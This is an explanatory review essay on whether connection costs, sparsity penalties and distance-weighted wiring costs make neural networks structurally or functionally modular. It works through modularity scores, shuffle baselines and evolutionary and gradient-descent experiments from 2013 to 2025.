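# Do connection costs or sparsity penalties make neural networks more modular?

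## The 2022 question and how modularity is measured

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. A network is modular if its units fall into groups with many or strong connections inside each group and few or weak ones between groups. People also call a network modular if its parts do separate jobs, and the two meanings are often confused. Animals are modular in both senses, since a heart and a liver are separate organs with separate jobs, but artificial networks often lack such clear divisions.

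In June 2022 CallumMcDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery published "Ten experiments in modularity, which we'd like you to run!" on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. According to *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022), the project behind the post began at that year's AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out safety research, with John Wentworth as mentor, and the Centre for Effective Altruism later funded it. The team wanted to know which conditions lead evolution or training to produce modular systems. One practical reason for the interest, which Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, is that an analyst can inspect a modular network one module at a time and then combine the findings.

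Experiment 4 on the post's list concerns connection costs. The post says that a penalty for having too many connections "tends to give you more modular solutions". The best-known support for this was a 2013 experiment in which Clune, Mouret and Lipson evolved small networks with and without a connection cost and got more modular ones with it. In a real brain, the cost of a connection also depends on its length, so the post suggests placing the units on a line or plane and penalizing longer connections more. The open questions it lists are whether an earlier result with a position-based cost, which it links to, replicates; how a plain total cost compares with a distance-weighted one in performance and modularity; whether it matters where the experimenter places the units; and what happens in bigger networks.

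### What a connection cost charges for

Training needs a loss, a number that says how badly the network does on its training examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A connection cost is a second term that the experimenter adds to the loss, so that training has to bring down the sum of the two. The L1 penalty charges for the total strength of the connections:

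loss(w) + λ · Σ |wᵢ|

Here the sum runs over all the weights and λ sets the price. An L0 penalty charges for their number and ignores their strength:

loss(w) + λ · (number of weights that are not zero)

More often L0 appears as a constraint: minimise the loss with at most K nonzero weights. A distance-weighted cost needs a position xᵢ for each unit i, and multiplies the strength of each connection by its length:

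loss(w) + λ · Σ |wᵢⱼ| · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

There is also the L2 penalty, λ · Σ wᵢ², which is common in machine learning and easy to take for a connection cost. It behaves differently, and one weight is enough to show how. Suppose the task alone would set the weight to some value a, and the loss is ½(w − a)². The L1 penalty pulls the weight towards zero with a constant force λ, however small the weight has become. The result is a − λ when a is larger than λ, and exactly zero when a lies between −λ and λ. The pull of L2 is 2λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, and the result is a/(1 + 2λ), which is never zero unless a was. With λ = 0.1, a weight that the task would put at 0.05 goes to zero under L1 and to about 0.042 under L2. A weight that the task would put at 1 ends at 0.9 under L1 and 0.83 under L2. So L2 takes more from the strong connection and leaves the useless one in place. (In a real training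 run L1 leaves many weights hovering very near zero, and the experimenter removes them with a cutoff.)

The LessWrong post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* treats both L1 and L2 as penalties on connections and concludes that both cause modularity. That conclusion seems premature for L2, which shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so individual connections weaken without disappearing. This is also true of the post's unusual definition of L2, which takes the square root of the sum of squared weights.

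L0 matches the idea of a limited number of wires most closely, but it is awkward to train with because the count does not change when a weight moves from 0.5 to 0.4, which gives gradient descent no signal. Pruning avoids this problem by setting the smallest or least useful weights to zero during or after training. Filan and colleagues trained their networks nearly to convergence and then kept training while raising the share of zero weights from 50% to 90%. They chose pruning because a pressure towards few connections is a plausible cause of modularity in biology.

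### Why modules might follow

Bushnaq argued in a comment that limiting the number of connections should make a network more modular. The network has to keep "the most necessary ones", and since some features of the world are more interlinked than others, the surviving connections should reflect that. He found it hard to imagine how this effect could fail to exist, though he did not think it was the only cause of modularity.

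Filan and colleagues squeezed two handwritten digits side by side into one image and trained a network to give the last digit of their sum. The network can process the digits separately until the final addition, so earlier connections between the two sides do little or nothing to lower the loss. The penalty still pushes them toward zero as strongly as any other connection. Under L1, a weight at zero stays there as long as moving it would lower the loss by less than λ per unit of weight. Connections between the two sides are the first to meet this condition, which leaves two groups of units that connect only near the output.

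But the penalty itself contributes nothing to this grouping, because no term in an L1 or L0 penalty refers to groups. Randomly reassigning a network's weights among its possible connections leaves both penalties unchanged. Similarly, eight units have eight links whether they form a single ring or two separate rings of four. If the weights are equal in size, the penalty is the same for both arrangements, even though the two rings are isolated groups and the single ring has no groups. If training produces two rings rather than one, the reason must lie in the loss.

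Whether a connection cost makes a network more modular depends on the task and on how the network solves it. The digit task was designed to split into separate subtasks. In many other tasks, the subtasks share intermediate results. A connection cost may then make the network less modular, because two subtasks that use the same units need fewer connections than two that each have their own. A network also need not split a task that a person would split in two, so it may be sparse without being modular. Bushnaq remarked that many early network designs mixed everything together and achieved a lower loss than designs with a separate part for each subtask.

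The first half of this objection doesn't apply to a distance-weighted cost, because moving a strong weight from a short connection to a long one changes the total penalty. But such a cost rewards short wiring, which may not match the parts of a task. Whether it does presumably depends on where the experimenter put the units, which is why the post's third question is a good one.

### Two scores

To find out whether a sparse network is also a grouped one, researchers need a number. The most widely used is Q. For a given division of a network into groups, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it as

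Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/m − (dₛ/2m)² ]

where m is the number of links in the whole network, lₛ is the number inside group s, and dₛ is the number of link ends attached to units of group s. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the group. The second is the share to expect by chance: cut every link into two ends, rejoin the ends at random, and (dₛ/2m)² is the probability that both ends of a link land in group s. The Q of a network is the highest value that any division of it achieves.

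The other score is the normalised cut, or n-cut, which Filan and colleagues use:

n-cut = Σₛ (weight of connections leaving group s) / (total weight of connections at units in group s)

Connections inside a group count twice in the denominator, once for each end. A low n-cut means the groups are well separated. If we pick one of the k groups at random, then pick one of its connection ends with probability proportional to the connection's weight, n-cut divided by k is the probability that the connection leads out of the group.

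Suppose a network has two groups of four units, with every pair of units linked inside each group and one link between the groups. Each group has 6 internal links, so the network has 13 links in all, and each group has 13 link ends. Q is 12/13 − 1/2, or 0.42. One of each group's 13 link ends belongs to the link between the groups, so n-cut is 1/13 + 1/13, or 0.15. The table compares this network with three others, each with eight units split into two groups of four.

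| Network of eight units | Links | Q | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full groups of four, one link between them | 13 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Every unit connected to every other | 28 | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| A single ring | 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two separate rings of four | 8 | 0.50 | 0 |

Applying either score to a trained network requires first turning the network into a graph. Filan and colleagues treat each unit as a point and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a link, so a strongly inhibiting connection counts as much as a strongly exciting one. They leave out the biases, the constants that help determine whether a unit responds. Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is computationally intractable for all but small networks, so they approximate it using spectral clustering with 12 groups. Their untrained networks of fully connected layers had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4. Dividing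 these by 12 shows that, on average, roughly 86% of a group's connection weight led out of the group.

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the same work, notes that multiplying every weight by the same number does not change n-cut. A penalty that only shrank all weights in proportion would therefore not change the score. However, n-cut can be misleadingly low when a division is lopsided. Some networks trained with L2 had an n-cut near zero only because a few small clumps of units had separated from the rest, and the team retrained those networks. Maximising Q can also miss groups. The essay *Modularity maximization considered harmful* shows that in a connected network with E links, this method cannot find more than √(2E) groups; in an example with 30 built-in groups, it found 18. The choice of score can even reverse a finding. A footnote to the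 2022 post reports a warning from Daniel Filan that a rerun of his group's experiments with a different measure had found no modularity beyond chance.

### The ring problem and the shuffle baseline

The ring in the table should be worrying, because it scores as more modular than the fully connected network but has no distinct groups. Every unit in it has the same position as every other, so there is no natural place to cut. Yet deleting 20 of the fully connected network's 28 links to make the ring raises Q from −0.07 to 0.25 and improves the n-cut from 1.14 to 0.50. Larger rings can score even higher. By the formula of Guimerà and colleagues, a ring of S units in r equal groups has a Q of (S − r)/S − 1/r, so a ring of 100 units divided into ten arcs of ten gets 0.80.

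One might suspect that rings are a special case, but random networks behave the same way. There are so many ways to divide a network that some division will nearly always look good. In a random network of 200 units with about four links each, Guimerà and colleagues calculate, a search will typically find seven groups with about 36 internal links apiece, where an arbitrary division would give about 8. That works out at a Q of roughly 0.49, higher than the two tidy groups of four in the table. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, derive how the effect depends on sparsity. For a random network of N units in which each pair has a link with probability p, they expect

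Q = 0.97 · √((1 − p)/(pN))

where pN is the average number of links per unit. For 10,000 units this gives 0.10 at a hundred links per unit, 0.24 at sixteen and 0.48 at four. Anything that thins out connections, a penalty included, will therefore raise Q even if it removes them blindly. An experiment that adds a connection cost, sees Q go up and stops there has shown that the cost made the network sparse.

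The remedy is to compare each network with scrambled copies of itself. Reichardt and Bornholdt describe a version that rewires the links at random but keeps each unit's number of links the same. Rewiring the ring of eight this way gives either another ring of eight or two smaller separate rings, which score higher. The ring therefore never scores higher than its baseline, which is the correct result. Filan and colleagues make 50 copies of a trained network, shuffle the weights within each layer, and compute the n-cut of each copy. The copies keep the original's sparsity and weight sizes but not its arrangement of weights. They also don't keep each unit's number of connections, so a network can differ from its copies partly because some units have many more connections than others. Filan and colleagues use "absolute clusterability" for how low the network's n-cut is, and "relative clusterability"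 for how far it lies below the n-cuts of the copies. Before pruning, L1 improved the absolute score but worsened the relative one.

Even a Q well above that of the shuffles is evidence only about wiring. A ring of 100 units, each linked to its five nearest neighbours on either side, has a Q of about 0.65 without being trained on any task, compared with 0.29 for a random network with as many links. A distance-weighted cost favours this kind of wiring, so a higher Q than the shuffles is a weaker result for that cost than for L1.

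These scores measure structural modularity, the degree to which connections fall inside groups. Functional modularity is the degree to which different parts of a network carry out different subtasks. To test for it, an experimenter has to intervene on the network by removing a group to see which abilities are lost, running the group in isolation, or retraining it while the rest stays fixed. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules under Resource Constraints*, found that structural modularity does not generally guarantee specialised function in artificial networks. For instance, two well-separated groups in the digit network might each read both digits, and a score computed from the weights between units would be just as high.

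## Evolved networks: the 2013 result and its tests

Neuroscientists have long suspected that brains become modular as a side effect of saving on wiring. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) cite Santiago Ramón y Cajal's 1899 textbook for the idea. They also describe one earlier experiment that came close to testing it, in which Jacobs and Jordan (1992) gave simulated learning networks a bias toward short connections and the networks became more modular. Bullinaria (2001) did not get the same result with other learning algorithms, so the modularity may have depended as much on the learning algorithm as on the bias toward short connections.

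In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed a different cause of modularity. The networks they evolved towards one fixed goal were not modular, but networks became modular when the goal kept switching between different combinations of the same subtasks. For example, the goal might change from detecting objects on both the left and the right to detecting an object on either side. They proposed that, over many such changes, the population moves to a region where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that this region seems to consist of modular networks. Biologists call the regime "modularly varying goals", and in 2013 it was the leading explanation of modularity, although nobody knew how many natural environments change in this way or how fast. The finding may also be fragile, since by June 2022 the team behind the LessWrong post had tried to reproduce the neural network part of it and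 had not yet succeeded.

### The retina experiment

Clune and colleagues kept the goal fixed and penalized connections. Their networks had eight inputs representing the pixels of a small retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the network had to give a positive output when there was an object on both sides and a negative output otherwise. This task can be split into judging each side separately and then combining the two answers. They tested every network on all 256 possible patterns of black and white pixels, and measured its performance as the share it got right.

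The networks have at most 8, 4 and 2 units in the three layers between the inputs and the single output, and connections run only from one layer to the next. Each connection has a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2. Each run evolves a population of 1,000 initially random networks for 25,000 generations. Better networks leave more copies, and the copies mutate. Each copy has a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, and about two of its weights move up or down a step. The team did 50 runs that selected only for performance and 50 that also selected for low connection cost.

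The main version of the cost adds up the squared lengths of all the connections that exist:

cost = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²

This is a distance-weighted cost, but it ignores connection strength, so a weight of 2 adds no more to it than a weight of 1. The experimenters fix the positions of the inputs and the output. The program then chooses the positions of the units in between that minimize the cost, so a poor layout of those units never raises it.

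The algorithm treats cost and performance as separate objectives, with no λ weighting one against the other. To choose a parent, it draws two networks at random. Three-quarters of the time it compares them only on performance. The other quarter, it prefers a network only if that network is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. Suppose network A gets 250 patterns right at a cost of 100, and network B gets 248 right at a cost of 60. The algorithm usually chooses A. When cost counts, neither network meets the condition, so the algorithm chooses whichever is less like the rest of the population in performance and cost. If both get 250 right, it chooses B whenever cost counts. The selection pressure on cost is therefore weak, and mostly favors the lower-cost of two networks that perform equally well.

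| Result | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solves the left side and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median performance | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

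For the last two rows, the team took 50 networks from each condition, all of which already solved the first goal perfectly, then changed the goal and let evolution continue. The networks from the cost condition therefore did not start with better performance. In a separate experiment, combining the cost with changing goals gave a higher Q than the cost alone.

Adding selection for low connection costs surprisingly improved performance, although a score of 0.98 means only about five mistakes in 256. Clune and colleagues suggest that networks with fewer connections have fewer values for evolution to tune, and that a mutation in a modular network does less damage elsewhere. They also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and Q. Perfect networks were spread widely across these combinations, including those with high cost and low Q, so selection for performance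 alone would not move a population away from such networks. Among the perfect networks with the lowest costs, lower cost went with higher Q.

### How much of the effect is sparsity

Clune and colleagues ran several controls. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also raised Q and performance, so the effect does not depend on geometry. Shuffling the positions of the inputs gave a median Q of 0.35, not significantly different from the 0.42 without shuffling. To test whether any second objective would have the same effect, they assigned each network a random number and selected for high numbers. Q and performance stayed significantly below the levels reached with the connection cost. They also made mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. Without a connection cost, this did not make the networks sparser or more modular.

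The networks in the mutation control kept their connections, so the control cannot show whether a network that became sparse for some other reason would also become modular. Two other results suggest that it would, at least in part. The first comes from a task that could not be split into separate parts. The network had to detect whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from all eight. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the retina task. Second, among random networks that had not undergone selection, those with lower connection costs had higher Q, as expected, since Q rises as connections become sparser. None of the controls compares an evolved network with shuffled copies of itself, so they do not show how much of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 would remain after adjusting for sparsity.

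The separated inputs are better evidence. Eight inputs can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and only one of these separates left from right, so thinning alone should rarely produce it. Geometry might help, because the four left inputs lie side by side and the connection cost favors short connections. For the control with shuffled positions, the main text gives Q and performance but not the share of runs in which the inputs separated. Geometry is a less plausible explanation for the 39% of runs in which one unit gave the correct answer for the left side on every pattern and another did so for the right side. Those networks had solved the two subtasks in separate places, though this is inferred from the units' outputs. A stricter test would disable one side and check that the other still works.

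The same pattern appeared on logic tasks. In one of them, the network must give five separate answers, each depending on its own pair of inputs. Nearly every run with the connection cost produced a module for each pair, compared with almost none without it. Connections between pairs are useless here, so the task is close to the best case for a connection cost.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), including Clune and Mouret, came closer to separating modularity from the properties that accompany it. They tested whether a connection cost also produces hierarchy, meaning modules made of smaller modules, using a logic task with that structure. The network had to combine neighbouring inputs with AND, combine the results in pairs with XOR (true when exactly one of two things is true), and join those two results with a final AND. They ran each condition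 30 times, and the cost counted in every comparison instead of a quarter of them. Networks with the cost again had a higher Q. They also solved more of the intermediate steps. The team counted a step as solved if some unit, or group of units in one layer, separated the true cases from the false ones. Across all the networks, the share of steps solved correlated strongly with Q (0.87) and even more strongly with hierarchy (0.96).

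Mengistu and colleagues then added a condition that rewarded networks for low Q as well as high performance and low connection cost. Q fell to the level of networks evolved without a cost, but the new networks still solved more of the intermediate steps and adapted faster to a new task. Mengistu and colleagues attribute the faster adaptation to hierarchy, though they concede that sparsity may explain some or all of it. The result about intermediate steps seems to me more important for modularity, because it suggests that a connection cost can lead a network to divide a task into separate functions without forming the well-separated groups that Q measures. Béna and Goodman found the reverse, that well-separated groups need not have separate functions.

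In *Modularity and Sparsity* (2016), Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues evolved controllers for ten small physical swimming robots, each with two light sensors and a flapping tail. They selected for the amount of light a robot gathered, with no penalty for connections, and predicted that sparsity and Q would both rise as the robots improved. Over ten generations the amount of light gathered doubled, but neither sparsity nor Q showed a trend. Within generations, selection acted more strongly on sparsity than on Q, and the two were correlated (r = 0.407). The team calls this strong evidence that modularity is a by-product of sparsity. That overstates the result, because the predicted rise did not happen and removing connections at random would produce such a correlation anyway. A programming fault also made the controllers' signals swing wildly. The most successful family of robots had no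 connections to the unit that sets how fast the tail flaps. The team thinks this helped by shutting out noise, which has little to do with dividing up a task.

### Whether modules help, and whether evolution finds them

Modules might let a network learn something new without overwriting what it already knows. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested this with simulated animals that have to learn which foods are poisonous. Each summer offers four foods and each winter four others, and two of each four are always poisonous. A season lasts five days and a life three years, so an animal that forgets the summer foods over the winter has to learn them again. The cost was the number of connections, and each condition had 100 evolutionary experiments of 20,000 generations. Networks evolved with the cost were more modular, learned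 faster in their first summer and winter, and performed better over the following years. The advantage shrank when seasons were longer. But the cost changed both sparsity and modularity, so the comparison does not show which protected the memories.

Selection for performance rarely produces modular networks, which is odd if they perform better. In *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* (2016), Tosh looked for an explanation in larger networks. He and McNally had earlier compared networks with fixed wiring, and found that a modular design did worse than one of two non-modular designs with 25 units, but better than both with 145. Tosh then let the wiring of the large network evolve without a connection cost. In the many variants he tried, it never became more modular than a randomised control, and it usually ended up performing worse than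 the fixed designs. Tosh's explanation is that evolution by small changes gets stuck at mediocre solutions. Another possibility is that selection on the wiring was weak, since about half of the possible connections were present at the end, as they would be if connections had been switched on and off at random.

Tosh got better results by evolving a small network, duplicating it with all its weights, connecting the copy to new inputs, and repeating this until there were 16 modules. Performance dropped after each duplication but then generally climbed above its earlier level. These results don't contradict the 2013 result, because Tosh never penalized connections. They support the claim that there can be good modular networks that selection for performance alone will not produce.

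In *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives*, Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen (2019) rewarded Q directly instead of using a connection cost. They used the retina task and the same kind of network as Clune and colleagues, with 50 runs per condition. The networks reached a higher Q than in any other condition, but only 22% of them divided the inputs into left and right. When the experimenters rewarded that division instead, 92% did. In the 2013 experiment, 56% of the networks evolved with a connection cost made the division, although the cost did not refer to groups or sides. The comparison is loose because the experiments differ in other ways, such as how often the second objective counted, but it suggests that rewarding a high Q is a poor way to get modules that match the task.

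The same team also scrambled the task by choosing at random which 64 of the 256 patterns should get a positive answer, so that the left and right sides no longer had separate meanings. Rewarding Q then led to worse performance than selecting for performance alone. In a third task, a simulated six-legged robot had to walk. Rewarding networks for adopting the division that the experimenters guessed would be sensible did not help much. Networks rewarded for Q never adopted that division, and they walked about as well as networks rewarded for adopting it. For a task like this, there may be no single right set of modules for a connection cost to produce.

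### Small networks and a different kind of search

The retina network can have up to 106 connections and 23 biases, or 129 parameters. Tosh's largest networks had thousands of connections, but he did not test a connection cost on them. The evolutionary evidence for connection costs therefore comes from small networks, mostly on tasks that the experimenters chose because they split into parts.

Evolution also has an advantage over gradient descent. It only has to rank whole networks, so it can penalize the number of connections directly, and a mutation can remove a connection outright. Gradient descent needs a substitute penalty, which may produce quite different networks.

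## Networks trained by gradient descent: weight penalties and wiring length, 2020 to 2025

The best evidence on weight penalties comes from Filan and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with and without the penalties and compared each classifier with 50 shuffled copies of itself. Most were fully connected, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. These had four layers of 256 units between input and output and learned to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Training ran for 20 passes through the images, then 20 more while pruning removed 90% of the weights. The team ran each condition five times, and every condition in the table reached about 98% accuracy.

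| Training | n-cut of trained networks | n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs with a lower n-cut than all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no pruning | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning alone | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 alone | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L1 with pruning | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout with pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |

Pruning alone made the networks only slightly more grouped than chance. Untrained networks have an n-cut of about 10.3, and training and pruning lowered it by about 1.4. The shuffled copies are about 1.1 below the untrained level, so sparsity and weight sizes account for roughly four-fifths of the drop. Even after pruning, about 74% of a group's connection weight led out of the group, on average. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* calls such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which seems right.

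L1 alone also lowered the n-cut, from about 10.3 to 9.06. But randomly shuffling the same weights gave an average of 6.50, so the trained weights were less grouped than chance. Adding pruning to L1 raised the n-cut to 10.06, close to that of an untrained network, while the n-cut after shuffling fell to 2.72. Networks trained on pictures of clothing showed the same pattern.

The LessWrong essay on regularization and generalization cites this work as showing that L1, L2 and pruning all increase modularity. In these networks, L1 does so only by the absolute score before pruning. The pruning result may also be unreliable, given Filan's warning about the rerun with a different measure.

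### Why the shuffled copies score so low

An n-cut of 2.72 across 12 groups means that only about 23% of a typical group's connection weight leaves the group. That much organisation would be odd in random wiring, so it's more likely that the shuffled networks fall into fragments. If L1 leaves only a few strong weights, shuffling scatters them, and many end up in small clumps almost unconnected to anything else. Each clump then counts as a nearly perfect group. A trained network can't fall apart this way, because its strong weights have to form paths from the image to the answer.

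This explanation is an inference that Filan and colleagues did not test. The closest support is their finding that small disconnected clumps gave some L2 networks an n-cut near zero. The explanation also depends on L1 having shrunk most of the surviving weights to almost zero. Keeping 10% of the weights leaves about 26 incoming connections per unit in the middle layers, and a random network with that many connections of similar strength would not split into disconnected clumps.

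If the explanation is right, the shuffle baseline is too strict for L1, because it compares a working network with fragments that could not compute anything. But a less strict baseline would not make L1 with pruning look modular, since its absolute score is hardly better than an untrained network's.

### What the grouping depends on

Pruning alone does not produce groups beyond chance. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and after pruning their n-cut was nearly the same as that of their shuffled copies (9.34 against 9.33). With 3,000 images and longer training, the networks memorised the labels, and all ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. This fits the argument that a penalty on connections does not itself favour groups and that any grouping has to come from the loss.

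For digits, the gap between pruned networks and their copies also depended on the task. When the task was to add two side-by-side digits, pruned networks scored 8.46 and their copies 9.18. The gap was smaller, 8.92 against 9.04, when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. For pictures of clothing, the two versions of the task gave similar gaps.

L1 did produce groups on one task, in which the network received two numbers, x and y, and had to compute 512 different polynomials built from terms such as x²y. The same few terms appear in many of the polynomials, so it is efficient to compute each term once and then combine them. L1 with pruning gave an n-cut of 6.67 against 8.47 for the shuffled copies, and all five runs scored lower than every copy. Pruning alone gave 8.01 against 9.30, so L1 widened the gap, but it also made the test error about eight times as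 high. The shuffled copies scored far above 2.72 here, so L1 had presumably thinned the weights less drastically than on the digits.

The results changed again in small convolutional networks, which slide the same filters across the whole image. Pruning alone left these networks less grouped than their copies (10.46 against 10.03 on digits). L2 without pruning made them clearly more grouped (8.05 against 10.25), but adding pruning to L2 removed the effect. All these results are hard to explain with a single rule.

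Dropout had a more consistent effect in the fully connected image classifiers. It turns off randomly chosen units at each training step and is not a connection cost. Combined with pruning on the digits, it tripled the gap between the trained networks and their copies.

There are also much more modular solutions than these methods found. Before training, Filan and colleagues assigned each unit between the input and output to one of ten groups, weakened the initial weights between groups and strengthened those within them. After the usual training and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75, against 9.20 for the copies, with no loss of accuracy. Recognising digits well therefore doesn't require a high n-cut, but gradient descent with L1 or pruning doesn't reach the more modular solutions from ordinary initial weights.

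### Charging for length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a distance-weighted cost that gradient descent can minimise, as part of a method called Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They space the units of each layer evenly along a line of width A and stack the layers at a distance y from one another. The length dᵢⱼ of a connection is its sideways distance plus y, and training minimises

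loss + λ · (Σ dᵢⱼ · |wᵢⱼ| + y · Σ |bᵢ|)

where the bᵢ are the biases. Unlike the 2013 cost, this one charges for strength as well as length. If A is zero, all connections are equally long and the penalty reduces to L1.

Gradient descent can get stuck with a strong long connection, because weakening it would hurt performance before a shorter one could replace it. The method therefore also swaps the positions of units within a layer. About every 200 steps, it picks the units with the largest total weight in each layer and swaps each with whichever unit reduces the wiring cost most. A unit keeps all its connections when it moves, so the network still computes the same function.

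With this method, the network split into two separate halves when one output depended on two of the inputs and the other output on the remaining two. On MNIST digits, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%. In another experiment, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. It formed three groups that look separate, but removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the groups to voters whose combined answer corrects errors, which would mean that the three groups work together on one task.

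They judged modularity mostly by eye, which is risky. One comparison includes a network trained with plain L1 and swapping. Plain L1 ignores position, so the swaps should have no effect on training, and the result should be the ordinary L1 network with its units drawn in a different order. Yet they describe networks of this kind as reasonably interpretable and the ordinary L1 network as not modular, so at least some of the visible improvement must come from the order in which the units are drawn.

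### Position and grouping

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, measured spatial clustering instead of judging it by eye. They trained a recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another over time, on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and primates. The network had 400 units arranged on a square grid. After training, the team grouped the important units into functional clusters according to which tasks made their activity vary. They then counted the units with no neighbour from their own cluster, measured how spread out the clusters were, and compared both results with those from 10,000 random rearrangements of the units.

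Units from the same cluster sat much closer together than expected by chance in networks trained with Brain-Inspired Modular Training, but not in networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty. The result held when the units sat on a line instead of a grid, and on a harder set of 84 tasks.

The comparison can't show that a distance cost produces modules and L1 does not. In a fully connected layer, exchanging two units along with all their connections changes neither the loss nor the L1 penalty. As Liu, Khona and colleagues point out, nothing in training such a network favors placing similar units together. L1 would fail this test even if it produced perfectly separate modules, because each module's units would be scattered over the grid.

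Q and n-cut, by contrast, depend only on which units connect, not on where they sit. Two isolated groups whose members alternate along a line have a high Q but no spatial clustering. A ring can have very short connections but has no natural groups. A fairer test would rearrange the trained L1 network to make its wiring as short as possible and then repeat the measurement, or compute Q for both networks and their shuffled versions.

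The *Growing Brains* result does provide some evidence about wiring, though. The distance penalty applied only to connections among the 400 units, so if units with similar functions ended up close together, they were probably also strongly connected.

### Comparing distance costs with plain ones

Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) measured the modularity score Q in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*. They trained networks of 128 spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits. Pulses take longer to reach more distant units, and gradient descent adjusts the units' positions as well as the weights. With a distance-weighted L1 penalty, Q rose steadily as the penalty got stronger. With a plain L1 penalty, Q rose somewhat but peaked before the strongest penalty.

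The steady rise in Q is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distance cost favours local wiring, which raises Q by itself, and the team did not compare these Q values with those of shuffled networks. At the most extreme penalty, the networks with plain L1 no longer needed any of the connections among their 128 units, so their Q there means little. Plain L1 did better on a different measure, the clustering coefficient, which is how often two units connected to a third are also connected to each other. For this measure, the team did compare the results with those of shuffled networks.

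The study is also relevant to the 2022 question of whether the placement of units matters. Mészáros and colleagues argue that if units could move freely and distance were only a cost, the units would probably all gather at the centre, removing the pressure for modular structure. In their networks, distance is also useful because longer connections delay signals. They also apply the distance penalty only to the weights. In the 2013 experiment, the fixed inputs and output prevented the units from all gathering in one place.

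The most direct comparison of distance-weighted and plain penalties comes from Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They trained small networks by reinforcement learning, which rewards success instead of supplying correct answers, to move around a grid and reach a goal. Their penalty is

λ · Σ log((dᵢⱼ − s) · |wᵢⱼ| + 1)

where s is a constant that makes the shortest connections almost free. Under L1, two weights of size 1 cost as much as one weight of size 2. Under the logarithm, at a distance factor of 1, the two cost 1.39 and the one costs 1.10. The penalty therefore favours a few strong connections over many weak ones, and comes closer to counting connections than L1 does. The method also swaps units, prunes the network and finishes training without the penalty.

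As the penalty increased, the networks developed separate modules for movement along different axes. In a three-dimensional grid, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83%. In a task where the agent had to go to the correct one of two keys, both modules kept using the information about which key was correct, as expected when two subtasks need the same input. By the time modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11% to 13% in the two games with moving obstacles, and by less than 1% in the key task.

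Soligo and colleagues then removed the distance weighting and the swapping separately, and compared networks with similar success rates. Both features made modules more isolated, meaning that more of their connection weight stayed inside them. This advantage shrank as the penalty got stronger, probably because a network with very few connections has isolated pathways wherever its units are placed. Distance weighting also made groups based on the weights more closely match groups of units with similar activity, and this benefit grew with the penalty. This suggests that sparsity alone can separate a network into parts, and that penalizing length helps those parts match what the units do. However, the isolation scores have no shuffle baseline, so some of the separation may come simply from having fewer connections.

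### A penalty that mixes L1 and L2

Charging for length is not the only way to change L1. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, derived a penalty from a property of real neurons, whose activity varies more when they are more active. For a network with one layer of hidden units between input and output, it is

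Σₖ (Σⱼ vⱼₖ²) · (Σᵢ |wₖᵢ|)

where wₖᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit k, and vⱼₖ is the weight from that unit to output j. For each hidden unit, the penalty multiplies an L2 term for its outgoing weights by an L1 term for its incoming ones.

The test used about the simplest modular task possible, copying four inputs to four outputs through 32 hidden units that only compute weighted sums. The mixed penalty divided the hidden units into four groups, one for each input. The L2 penalty produced dense wiring without modules, because the sum of squared weights is the same whether the hidden units carry one input each or rotated blends of all four.

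L1 gave sparse wiring that Qian and colleagues also classify as non-modular. This is surprising, because the exact solution with the smallest L1 penalty appears to be four separate chains, each with one hidden unit and two weights of size 1. L1 therefore doesn't favour mixing here. Training may have stopped at a solution with a larger penalty, or the classification may reflect a preference for groups of several hidden units over single chains.

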